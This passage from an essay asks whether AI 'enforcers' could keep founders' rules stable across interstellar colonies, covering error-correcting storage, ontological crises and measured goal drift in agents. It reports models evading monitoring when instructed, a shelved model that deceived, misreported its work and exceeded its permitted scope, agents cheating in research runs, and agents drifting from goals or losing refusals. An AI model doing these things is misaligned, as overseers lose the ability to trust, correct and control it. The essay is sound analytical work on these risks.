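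The number of tests is a smaller problem. If a system fails in a fraction p of situations, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. On Ord's illustrative numbers, the enforcers could miss no more than one attempted catastrophe in ten million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the testers would need to run about 30 million simulated attempts without a miss. A civilisation that can reach other stars could probably run that many. But the result would apply only to the kinds of attempt the testers had thought of, and the settlers might invent others.

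### Where alignment stood in late 2026

In 2026 the leading laboratories were testing language models as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to, and concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works.

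Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than interpreting the network itself, but it is much less conclusive because the written reasoning may leave out what matters. OpenAI's call for other methods suggests that the transparency Finnveden and colleagues hoped for was still some way off.

A critical review, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from flag counts on everyday tasks. The arithmetic supports this objection, because even if Astra had received no flags in 54,000 tasks, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the flag rate was below about one in 18,000, and only for tasks of that kind.

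OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model was nevertheless better at completing complex work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

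An enforcer would need the same balance. It must persist when settlers obstruct an inspection, without taking powers that the founders never granted. Encouragingly, OpenAI's tests revealed the problem before release, but OpenAI had to investigate the cause even though it had trained the model itself. Founders who improved their enforcer's abilities late in the project could not assume its earlier test results still held.

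Anthropic reported better results for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but said the testing still had limits. The model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

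That rating refers to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers earlier models. The company judged it very unlikely that those models had severe, unknown misalignment that broadly affected their behaviour. It based this on experience with previous models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it had trained these models, and its alignment tests. It also listed ways it could be wrong. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger, and some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. An enforcer that behaved well on Earth but badly after three centuries in a colony would be an extreme case of context-dependent misalignment.

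The low rating also depends partly on safeguards outside the models. Anthropic monitors their use inside the company, runs them in restricted computing environments and reviews changes they make to code. An enforcer would have no such outside checks after launch, so a model that is safe enough to use within Anthropic might not be safe enough to govern a colony.

Anthropic released two newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk remained low, but called borderline decisions about Anthropic's risk categories "a function of vibes". There was still no agreed way to measure whether a system was aligned.

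### AI systems that do alignment research

Tens of millions of simulations and the analysis of a whole network would be too much work for human researchers, so the founders would have to give most of it to AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested an early version of this with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to choose their next attempt. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

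The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and left the models' general abilities largely intact. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so founders have reason to test in many different ways.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The team excluded 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs it monitored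 because the agents had cheated.

The experiment worked because each failure could be scored. Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that are harder to check, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. Checking whether a model will stay loyal to a set of rules for thousands of years is even harder, because nobody can wait that long for the result.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how using AIs to do alignment research could go wrong even if none of them tried to sabotage it. The research includes vague tasks that are difficult to supervise, and the AIs could make systematic errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. A commercial developer might discover the mistake after release and withdraw the model, but founders who made the same mistake would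 already have sent the misaligned system to every colony.

### From days to millennia

The 2026 results are good evidence that developers can measure some kinds of bad behaviour, reduce them through training and catch some regressions before release, all of which founders would need to do. They provide much less evidence about behaviour over long periods. According to NDTV Profit, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can work independently for hours or days, and a thousand years is about 365,000 days. Nobody has watched an advanced AI agent do the same job for a decade, let alone a job in which intelligent people kept looking for ways around it.

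The founders could narrow this gap with a long trial in the Solar System, perhaps by putting the founding copy in charge of a settlement on Mars for two or three centuries. There it would deal with real people and real attempts at evasion, while Earth could still intervene within hours or months. The trial would reveal many honest mistakes, which the founders could correct before sending copies any further. It would reveal less about disloyalty, because a disloyal enforcer could behave well until the trial ended. The founders could delay its messages by several years to imitate a distant posting, but an enforcer with a telescope would recognise the Sun and know it was still near Earth.

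## Storing and copying goals without errors

Once the founders trust the founding copy, they have to keep it unchanged for as long as the regime lasts and give every colony an identical copy. Of the six links in the argument, engineers understand this one best. Most of the methods date from the mid-twentieth century, and hard drives and mobile phones rely on some of them.

### A text, an AI mind or an emulated person

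The founders could store their rules as text. A rule such as "Nobody may build self-replicating weapons" takes up a few hundred bits and would survive on a steel plate. But a text records little of what its authors meant. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which let its authors influence people thousands of years later. It contains too little of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about moral problems that came with later technology. A longer text would help only with cases its authors foresaw.

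A stored AI mind could also judge cases that nobody foresaw. It would remember the borderline cases that the founders discussed with it before launch, and it could store a large amount of data about them to predict what they would have said. Suppose settlers build a mining robot that can make all its own parts except one chip. The wording of the ban is unclear here, but the mind could compare the robot with hundreds of similar machines it had discussed with the founders. Its answer might be wrong, but it would be based on far more of the founders' thinking than a one-sentence rule can record.

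The third option, a founder's brain copied into software, has the drawbacks described earlier, but the colony could question the founder directly, in as much detail as it liked.

A mind also has disadvantages as a record. Settlers can read a text and protest when the enforcer departs from it, but nobody can read a rule off trillions of stored numbers. One wrong number might affect the mind's judgement only in rare situations and go unnoticed for centuries, whereas a misprint in a text is easy to spot. The founders could publish the text so that settlers know the rules, but they would have to preserve the mind itself bit for bit.

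### How copies repair one another

Radiation or ageing can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest protection is to keep three copies and regularly compare them, position by position. If two copies have a 0 where the third has a 1, the computer changes the 1 to a 0. This fails only if two copies have flipped in the same place since the last repair.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mind takes up 10¹³ bits (1.25 terabytes), each bit has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of flipping in a year, and a computer repairs the copies once a year. A single copy would collect 1,000 errors a year. With three copies, the chance that two particular copies flip at the same position in the same year is (10⁻¹⁰)² = 10⁻²⁰. There are three such pairs and 10¹³ positions, so the expected loss is 3 × 10⁻⁷ bits a year. With five copies, a bit is lost only if three copies flip at the same position in the same year.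 There are ten ways to choose the three, so the expected loss is 10 × 10⁻³⁰ × 10¹³ = 10⁻¹⁶ bits a year.

| Copies | Expected lost bits per year | Over a million years | Over a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10⁹ | about 10¹² |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 | 300 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |

The yearly repair matters as much as the number of copies. If nobody compared the three copies for a million years, errors would pile up in each, and the majority would be wrong at about 300,000 positions instead of 0.3.

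Finnveden and colleagues link to a similar calculation they made for a reader who doubted their claim about billions of years. The reader asked how much longer a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would have to be to keep the chance of an error over a billion years below 1 per cent. Their answer assumes that working memory fails at a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and that a daily majority vote among copies corrects errors. An unprotected bit would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting the billion years. With three copies of every bit, the petabyte would still collect a million errors or more. With five, it would have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact.

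Their memory fails about 55 times as often as the one in the table and holds 800 times as much data, but five copies are enough in both cases. Going from three copies to five multiplies the expected loss by roughly three times the chance of a single bit flip. That chance is so small that the reduction in loss outweighs any plausible difference in the other numbers.

A single fire could still destroy all five copies, so the calculation assumes five separate sites with five copies each, or 25 in all. Each site has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of losing its data and is restored within a day. The chance that at least one site is intact at every moment of the billion years is then about 99.96 per cent. Only a few crucial files need this protection. A civilisation that protected everything this way would spend 96 per cent of its storage on redundancy and fall behind its rivals. For the mind in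 the table, 25 copies take up about 31 terabytes, which would fit on a few of today's hard drives.

A colony could keep backups at sites across a planet, its moons and their orbits. It would need its own because neighbouring colonies are too far away to replace lost data quickly. If the nearest one is five light-years away, a request and its answer take ten years. In that time, a site with a 0.1 per cent daily risk of losing its data has about a 97 per cent chance of losing it. A copy around another star is useful mainly after a colony has lost all of its own.

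### Codes and checksums

Complete copies are a wasteful form of redundancy. In 1950, the mathematician Richard Hamming published an error-correcting code that protects four data bits with only three check bits. Each check bit records whether the number of 1s in a group of data bits is odd or even. The first covers data bits 1, 2 and 4, the second covers 1, 3 and 4, and the third covers 2, 3 and 4. If data bit 3 flips, the second and third checks fail and the first still passes. Only data bit 3 is in exactly those two groups, so the computer flips it back. The code can repair any single error using seven bits in total, while three full copies would need twelve.

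Longer codes do much better. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved the noisy-channel theorem, which gives every noisy channel a capacity, the greatest amount of information it can carry reliably per transmitted bit. If the channel flips each bit independently with probability p, its capacity is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When 1 per cent of bits flip, the capacity C is about 0.92, so a sender needs only about 9 per cent more bits than the message contains. As long as the sender stays below capacity, coding the message in longer blocks can make the chance of error as small as desired. With plain repetition, the sender has to add more copies for every further improvement. The same mathematics covers storage, which amounts to sending a message to the future. Finnveden and colleagues note that the theorem does not give a method for constructing such codes, but the best current codes come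 close to the limit.

With too much damage, a vote among copies or an error-correcting code can produce a wrong result without warning. Computers therefore keep a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. If a file changes by accident, the chance that a good 256-bit checksum still matches is about one in 10⁷⁷. A checksum cannot repair a file, but it identifies the sound copies, so one sound copy is enough to restore the rest.

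In the example above, the founders could divide the 10¹³ bits into a billion blocks of 10,000 bits and give each block its own checksum, which would add less than 3 per cent to the storage needed. Each year, a block has about a 10⁻⁶ chance of being damaged in one copy and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of being damaged in all three. The expected loss is therefore 10⁻⁹ blocks a year. Voting among the same three copies would lose a bit about 300 times as often.

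A computer reads every block, compares it with its checksum and replaces any damaged block from an intact copy. It also counts the errors on each device, and the colony replaces a device when its count starts to rise. The colony should update one site at a time and check the result before starting the next, because a mistake in the repair program could otherwise ruin every copy at once.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

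An enforcer also has to compute, and an error in one step can spoil every step after it. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to stop such errors from accumulating. He ran the same calculation on three identical machines and fed their outputs into a component that takes the majority. If each output is wrong with probability η, and the voting component itself fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

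η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is below one in six, the error rate settles slightly above ε over many rounds. With components that fail 8 per cent of the time, for example, the results are wrong about 10 per cent of the time, however long the calculation. If ε is one in six or more, the errors grow until the output is no better than a coin toss. When von Neumann worked out a complete machine on this plan, he needed components that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time.

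Every further step tripled the number of parts in this machine, so a calculation of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them, which he thought was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. His second design replaces each wire with a bundle. A bundle counts as a yes if more than 93 per cent of its wires carry a signal, and as a no if fewer than 7 per cent do. After each operation, extra components bring the wires in the bundle back towards agreement.

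Von Neumann found that with components that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, bundles of about 20,000 wires were enough for every case he considered. One case was a machine of 10¹³ components, roughly the scale of a human nervous system, that should run for 10,000 years between serious errors. He first estimated that this machine would need bundles of 28,000 wires. At the rate he expected bundles to grow, extending the time between serious errors to a billion years would add only about 6,000 wires to each bundle.

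Finnveden and colleagues describe a simpler modern version. A program breaks a calculation into steps, runs each step several times on different hardware and passes on the most common output. Suppose each extra run cuts the chance of a wrong result by a factor of ten. With k runs, a step fails with probability 10⁻ᵏ, and a calculation of w steps fails with probability at most w × 10⁻ᵏ. To keep this to at most one in a million, k has to be at least log₁₀ w + 6. A calculation of 10²⁰ steps needs 26 runs of each step, and one of 10³⁰ steps, which is ten billion times as long, needs 36. The total work is w × k, which grows roughly as w log w.

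According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made von Neumann's estimate of the logarithmic overhead rigorous. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved that the overhead is unavoidable for at least one task, determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) shows that a computer can have both reliable calculation and reliable memory even if all its parts are unreliable.

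### Getting a copy to a new colony

The first enforcer in a colony would have to travel with the settlers, since nobody would be there to receive a transmission. At a tenth of the speed of light, the voyage to Proxima Centauri takes about 42 years, and cosmic radiation would damage memory faster than on Earth. If it flips bits 1,000 times as often as in the earlier example, a ship that carries three copies and repairs them yearly would lose about 13 bits on the way. Carrying five copies would cut the expected loss to about four millionths of a bit.

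Later copies could go by radio or laser. At a million bits per second, sending 10¹³ bits takes about four months, but at a thousand bits per second it takes more than 300 years. On Earth, a computer that receives a damaged packet can request it again. A colony at Proxima Centauri would wait eight and a half years for a replacement, so the sender has to include enough redundancy for the receiver to repair the message alone.

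On arrival, the colony would calculate the checksum of each copy and compare it with the value the founders set before launch. Earth or another colony could send this value separately, since it is only 256 bits long. The colony would then run the enforcer on a set of test cases with recorded answers. A program given the same starting state and inputs should produce identical outputs, so any difference suggests faulty hardware.

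These checks are very strong against accidents but weaker against deceit. Someone who can replace the file may also be able to replace its stored checksum. Cryptographers can also construct two different files with the same checksum under MD5 or SHA-1, older functions that were once widely used. A dishonest founder could use this method to give the testers one version of the enforcer and the ships another. Comparing complete copies bit by bit would expose the difference without cryptography, provided that groups who distrust one another had kept those copies separately. Even then, a match shows only that the colony has the file the founders approved.

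Hardware is harder to check than a file. Chips wear out, so the colony must eventually make new ones from local material, and a new chip could alter the enforcer's results even if the enforcer's file were perfect. Before retiring the old chips, the colony could run them alongside the new ones and compare their outputs. This would catch most accidental faults, but not a hidden circuit that responds only to one particular 128-bit number, because testers who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. To find such a circuit, the colony would have to cut open random samples and inspect them under a microscope. The enforcer would also have to control the factory from the start, because whoever runs the only chip factory in a star system can corrupt the enforcer without changing its stored goals.

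### Copying errors in self-replicating machines

Astronomers have argued since the 1980s about the long chains of copies that self-replicating probes would produce. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that civilisations would avoid building such probes because a mutation might turn the probes into something like a cancer. The physicist Frank Tipler conceded the danger but replied that engineers can build in restrictions that evolution never had. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) makes the same point by comparison with safeguards against corruption in electronic systems.

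*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) compares the probes with computer memory. A computer recharges every bit of its memory thousands of times a second, yet errors that nobody detects or corrects are negligibly rare across all the world's machines. Filling the galaxy with probes would take only about 100 billion replications, one for each star.

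Errors can build up in the machines as well as in their stored instructions. Axel Kowald, of the Institute for Ageing at Newcastle University, argued in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) that a line of self-copying probes could decay "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. Machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, so a slightly inaccurate machine builds a worse one, which builds a worse one still. Biologists know this problem from ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, because ribosomes consist partly of proteins and so make their own successors.

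In his toy model, each generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous one's ability to function, so the nth generation has 0.95ⁿ of the original ability. Replication fails when this falls to 10 per cent, which happens after 45 generations. If the stars are five light-years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light-years from home. They also slow down as they deteriorate, taking 29,000 years for the first 100 light-years and 114,000 for the next 100. A chain of copies from one edge of the Milky Way to the other would have about 20,000 links, and in this model it would survive only if each generation lost less than about 0.012 per cent of the previous one's ability.

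Copying the software perfectly does not answer this argument. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations, and concludes that this eliminates any cumulative catastrophe. The codes protect the blueprint but cannot fix a worn lathe. The cap would stop a line of machines before it became dangerous, but a regime that has to reach every new colony cannot use one because it must keep copying itself.

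Correcting the machinery against the blueprint defeats Kowald's argument. If a worn lathe makes a poor gear, the factory can measure the gear, compare it with the stored dimensions and discard it. The next lathe is then as good as the first, because the factory holds it to the original design regardless of defects in the lathe that made it. The measuring instruments must also be accurate, but engineers can calibrate them with the wavelengths of light that particular atoms emit, which are the same around every star.

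Kowald accepts that this is possible. In cells, too, errors grow without limit only when the ribosomes' accuracy is below a critical threshold. Living cells normally operate above that threshold, where the error rate settles at a stable level, as it does in von Neumann's voting machines. Kowald's toy model leaves out the stable outcome because he thinks no civilisation would make the effort to achieve it. Extra accuracy takes time and equipment, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most care little about probes that will arrive much later.

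That economic argument may be right about explorers, but it does not fit founders who would be paying for a regime that lasts as long as its colonies. It could still apply if the founders saved money on quality control to launch before somebody else. It also suggests that settlers who accept more defects could build factories faster than the enforcer can.

### What the result depends on

The numbers in this section depend on three assumptions. The first is that the data are discrete. A bit has only two possible values, so a computer can restore the right one exactly, whereas a continuous quantity such as a voltage can drift by amounts too small to notice. Finnveden and colleagues point out that almost all AI systems run on discrete numbers and that a digital machine can simulate an analogue one to any desired precision. They also know of no credible reason why AGI would need a quantum computer,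 for which error correction is less developed.

The second assumption, that errors are independent, is much weaker. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys all its bits at once, however they are encoded. Storing copies at distant sites solves that problem, but a bad batch of chips or a faulty repair program could reach every site. If the chance of some event ruining all the copies in a colony is one in a million per year, the colony has a 63 per cent chance of losing the enforcer over a million years, whether it keeps five copies or 5,000. The figure of 10⁻¹⁶ bits a year covers only random errors.

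Von Neumann assumed that each component fails with a fixed probability, whatever its inputs and history, but he called this assumption unrealistic. He also warned that a mistake could circulate inside a machine and keep returning to the component that made it. To prevent this, his design shuffles the wires of each bundle between operations.

The third assumption is that somebody keeps the system running. Information stored during a computation decays and needs active maintenance, as Gács (1986) stressed in work on reliable computing. The billion-year calculation also assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. If this stops, hardware failure is a greater danger than random bit flips. At the rates in the table, five copies left alone for 10,000 years would lose only about 10⁻⁴ bits to random flips, but the devices would have failed long before then,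 and no code can recover data from a magnetic disk that has lost its magnetism. A colony would most need its enforcer during a long war, but could lose it this way if it forgot how to make chips.

Even when all three assumptions hold, error correction cannot stop the drift that learning may cause. It relies on knowing the right value for each bit, and a decision about an unfamiliar factory has no stored right answer.

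### The objection that storage would work too well

Formation Research, a group that studies the risk of lock-in, agrees in a post on the online forum LessWrong that digital minds could preserve values perfectly for a very long time, but it sees this as a reason to worry. Even North Korea, which tried to keep its ideology intact, varied with the personality, health and competence of each new leader. If a digital ruler never had a successor, a mistake in its values could last as long as its hardware.

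Formation Research therefore looks for ways to weaken error correction on purpose. These include adding random noise to the numbers in the AI's neural network while it runs, restarting it regularly so that it has to give up control for a while, and designing it to wear out. The group admits that noise would probably make the system worse at everything. This could limit an autonomous dictator's ability to control humans, but it could also make autonomous cars worse at driving.

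This difficulty is severe for an enforcer, because noise would weaken the ban on self-replicating weapons as readily as a foolish restriction on harmless machines. A gap in enforcement during a restart would let settlers escape a bad regime, but it would also give an opening to anyone intent on destruction. Nobody could easily add such a weakness later, because the other copies would repair the noise like any other damage. The founders would have to build it in before launch, when they are most confident that their values are right.

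## Keeping an AI's behaviour stable while it learns

Even a perfect copy of the enforcer can stop upholding the rules after it reaches a colony. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction does not protect against changes that arise when a correct program processes correct data. The enforcer arrives knowing nothing about the colony, so it must process a great deal of data to learn which foundry makes which alloys, which officials falsify their accounts and what a normal week of shipping looks like. Each lesson changes the enforcer a little, and a checksum cannot show whether the change is good or bad.

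People's goals change when they go hungry, grow old, come under social pressure or hear a new argument. Finnveden and colleagues think designers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove these causes, which probably exist in humans because they helped our ancestors reproduce. New information is the hardest cause to remove, because an AI enforcer that ignored it would be useless.

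### Goals in a separate file, or spread through the mind

Designers might manage to keep an AI's goals in a separate file from everything it learns. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* suggested to Finnveden that stable values would then be the default, and that nobody would need an elaborate institution to preserve them. Finnveden agreed that storing the file with enough redundancy would work, and that most of the paper's discussion of drift would then be irrelevant. He had mostly pictured an AI that resembles a human being. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, with no clear line between them and the rest of the mind. If an AI enforcer works like that, years of dealing with smugglers might change how it weighs a threat as well as what it knows about smuggling.

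A separate file would help only if the rest of the mind kept acting on it. The file would also have to refer to things in the world, and the enforcer's understanding of those things may change.

### When a rule's concepts go out of date

An agent's ontology is its model of what the world consists of. When an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model, which may not mention atoms at all, it cannot plan until it has worked out what its goal now means.

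One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and a sensor reading is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. If an enforcer's goal were to see no weapons, it could succeed by switching off its cameras.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U₀(r) be the value of state r in the old model. For each state s in the new model, the agent estimates the probability φ(r | s) that s corresponds to r, and then gives s the value

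U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U₀(r).

To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each old end with the corresponding new one and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. This preserved the goal, because the right-hand end still had a value of 1 and every other position had 0. A goal about an inner position would have been preserved less well. If the agent's rule had been to keep off the third of the four positions, the same translation would have applied that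 rule fully to the fourth of the five and at about half strength to the middle one.

The method is ad hoc, as de Blanc says. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and applying it to large models would take too much computation.

Colonists could easily invent something that a rule only partly covers. Suppose the founders ban weapons of mass destruction and explain to the enforcer that these are devices built to kill large numbers of people by blast, poison or disease. Nine centuries later, settlers invent a film that assembles itself from dust and spreads over an asteroid to form a mirror for a solar power station. If the film reached a space habitat, it could cover the radiators, and the heat would kill everyone inside.

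Even a founding copy with every bit intact can leave open whether the film is a weapon, because the founders never said whether a device's purpose or its capacity to kill makes it one. The examples they had in mind combined both. If purpose decides, the film is legal, and anyone who wants a weapon could evade the ban by calling it a power station. If capacity decides, the film is forbidden, but so is every starship, since a ship at a tenth of light speed could destroy a city. The enforcer could also compare the film with cases it discussed with the founders and conclude that it is somewhat like a weapon.

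### Three signs of drift

The enforcer will decide about the film using facts that the founders never had. Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs that new information has changed an AI's values and not just its beliefs.

The clearest sign that an AI enforcer has gone wrong while learning is that it openly contradicts the founders' rules. If the founders banned anyone from keeping a device for killing a whole habitat, and the AI licensed one for that purpose, any sensible person would see the error.

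The second depends on the judgement of a less-informed version of the same AI. It reads a short, faithful summary of what the experienced version wants to do, and is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken. It might accept that the enforcer let settlers coat three asteroids, but be appalled that the enforcer had promised not to inspect the film's factories for fifty years. However, a good decision can sound terrible if the summary leaves out a crucial fact. For example, an enforcer that cut off a hospital's power may have done so to stop a bomb. Finnveden and colleagues therefore want either a strict definition of "faithful" or a very high bar for the less-informed version to conclude that the experienced one is wrong.

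The AI's judgement may also depend on something the AI itself considers irrelevant, such as the order of its briefing. For example, copies that hear about the solar power first might permit the film, while copies that hear about the radiators first might forbid it.

A decision that shows none of these signs is probably a proper response to new facts. For example, the enforcer might permit the film once the settlers have added a chemical that makes it dissolve near habitats. A less-informed copy would probably accept this after a fair summary, and the order of the evidence should make no difference. But a mistaken decision can also show none of these signs if an argument misleads every copy, whatever the order of the evidence. Copies may also disagree only because the founders' rule was vague from the start.

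### Measured drift in today's agents

Researchers have measured drift in language models that work as agents. In most of these tests, any drift happens without a change to the model's network. The agent works from a growing record of text, which contains its instructions, the messages it receives and its own past actions.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. Written instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, the agent traded shares after receiving news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, in this case profit. None of the messages directly ordered it to change its goal. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invested in companies suited to its assigned goal without pressure, minus the share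 under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.2, and the maximum is 1. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other removed most of the drift.

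In a harder test, the agents were told to pursue profit first and switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift in its purchases after the switch in 240 runs, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones. An enforcer would have a similar task if it suspended a rule in an emergency and had to restore it afterwards. On this evidence, it would be more likely to fail by leaving the exemption in place.

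When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, the agents drifted much less, so the length of the record did not explain the drift. When they replaced the agents' past answers with random strings, drift increased with the number of such answers. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

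Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the newer models drifted beyond minor fluctuations during 30 quarters of pressure.

AI agents are less steady when the pressure appeals to values they already hold. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve tasks and a rule, and added code comments containing arguments against the rule. In one test, the rule required agents to save time by skipping a security check, and the comments gave security reasons for breaking it. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It showed no such drift when the rule put security before speed and the comments gave reasons to favour speed. Settlers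 who wanted to stop an inspection might therefore have more success telling the AI enforcer that the inspection endangers patients than complaining that it is inconvenient. The test was limited because the programs were small and the rules were somewhat contrived to force a choice between two options.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that keep what they learn, which is closer to an enforcer's situation. One agent initially refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. It then worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. With these notes, it refused only 54.4 per cent, although nobody had tried to corrupt it. Models that changed their own networks by training on problems they had invented also became gradually less safe, according to measurements taken every ten training steps.

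Past success could mislead agents too. Shao and colleagues gave leading models records of earlier cases and the feedback on them. In more than 60 per cent of new cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had previously earned good feedback, even though it harmed the user or the business. For example, a medical agent told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. An AI enforcer that learned from settlers' satisfaction might learn to inspect less.

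These results apply only partly to an enforcer. The trading and coding agents got their goals from written instructions, while the founders would probably train the ban into the enforcer, and Arike and colleagues did not test trained goals. Training might make a rule more robust. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) studied what happens when software summarises an agent's record to save space and may leave out a rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. But the refusals that faded in the programming agent had also come from training. All these models are older than the best systems of late 2026, so the failure rates are out of date. The trading results still weaken the case for a separate file of goals, because some agents departed from their instructions even though these were intact and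 in view throughout.

### Resets and what they leave behind

Finnveden and colleagues look for ways to keep the whole institution stable even if some of its members change, since they do not assume that anyone can stop an individual AI from drifting. The simplest way is to reset each AI often.

Suppose an enforcer has a chance h of drifting on any given day, and that drift lasts until the next reset. If the colony resets it every T days, the enforcer spends about hT/2 of its time drifted, as long as hT is small. If h is one in 10,000 (an invented figure), that is 0.005 per cent of the time with daily resets and 1.8 per cent with yearly resets. With one reset a century, hT is no longer small, and the exact figure is about 73 per cent.

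Resetting an AI to its tested state removes all drift inside the AI since then, including drift that nobody noticed. It also keeps the AI's experience short, so testers can cover more of what it will meet. But the AI loses everything it has learned since that state. An inspector that forgets every night which foundry lied to it may believe the same lie the next day, and settlers who find a working trick can use it again after every reset. Finnveden and colleagues recommend frequent resets only for tasks that need little background.

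To reduce the loss, an enforcer could leave notes for its successor, but the notes might pass on its drift. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over the fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted direct pressure, continued in the same direction as GPT-4o mini. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a simulated emergency department, where agents decided the order in which patients saw a doctor, the effect was weaker and most models recovered.

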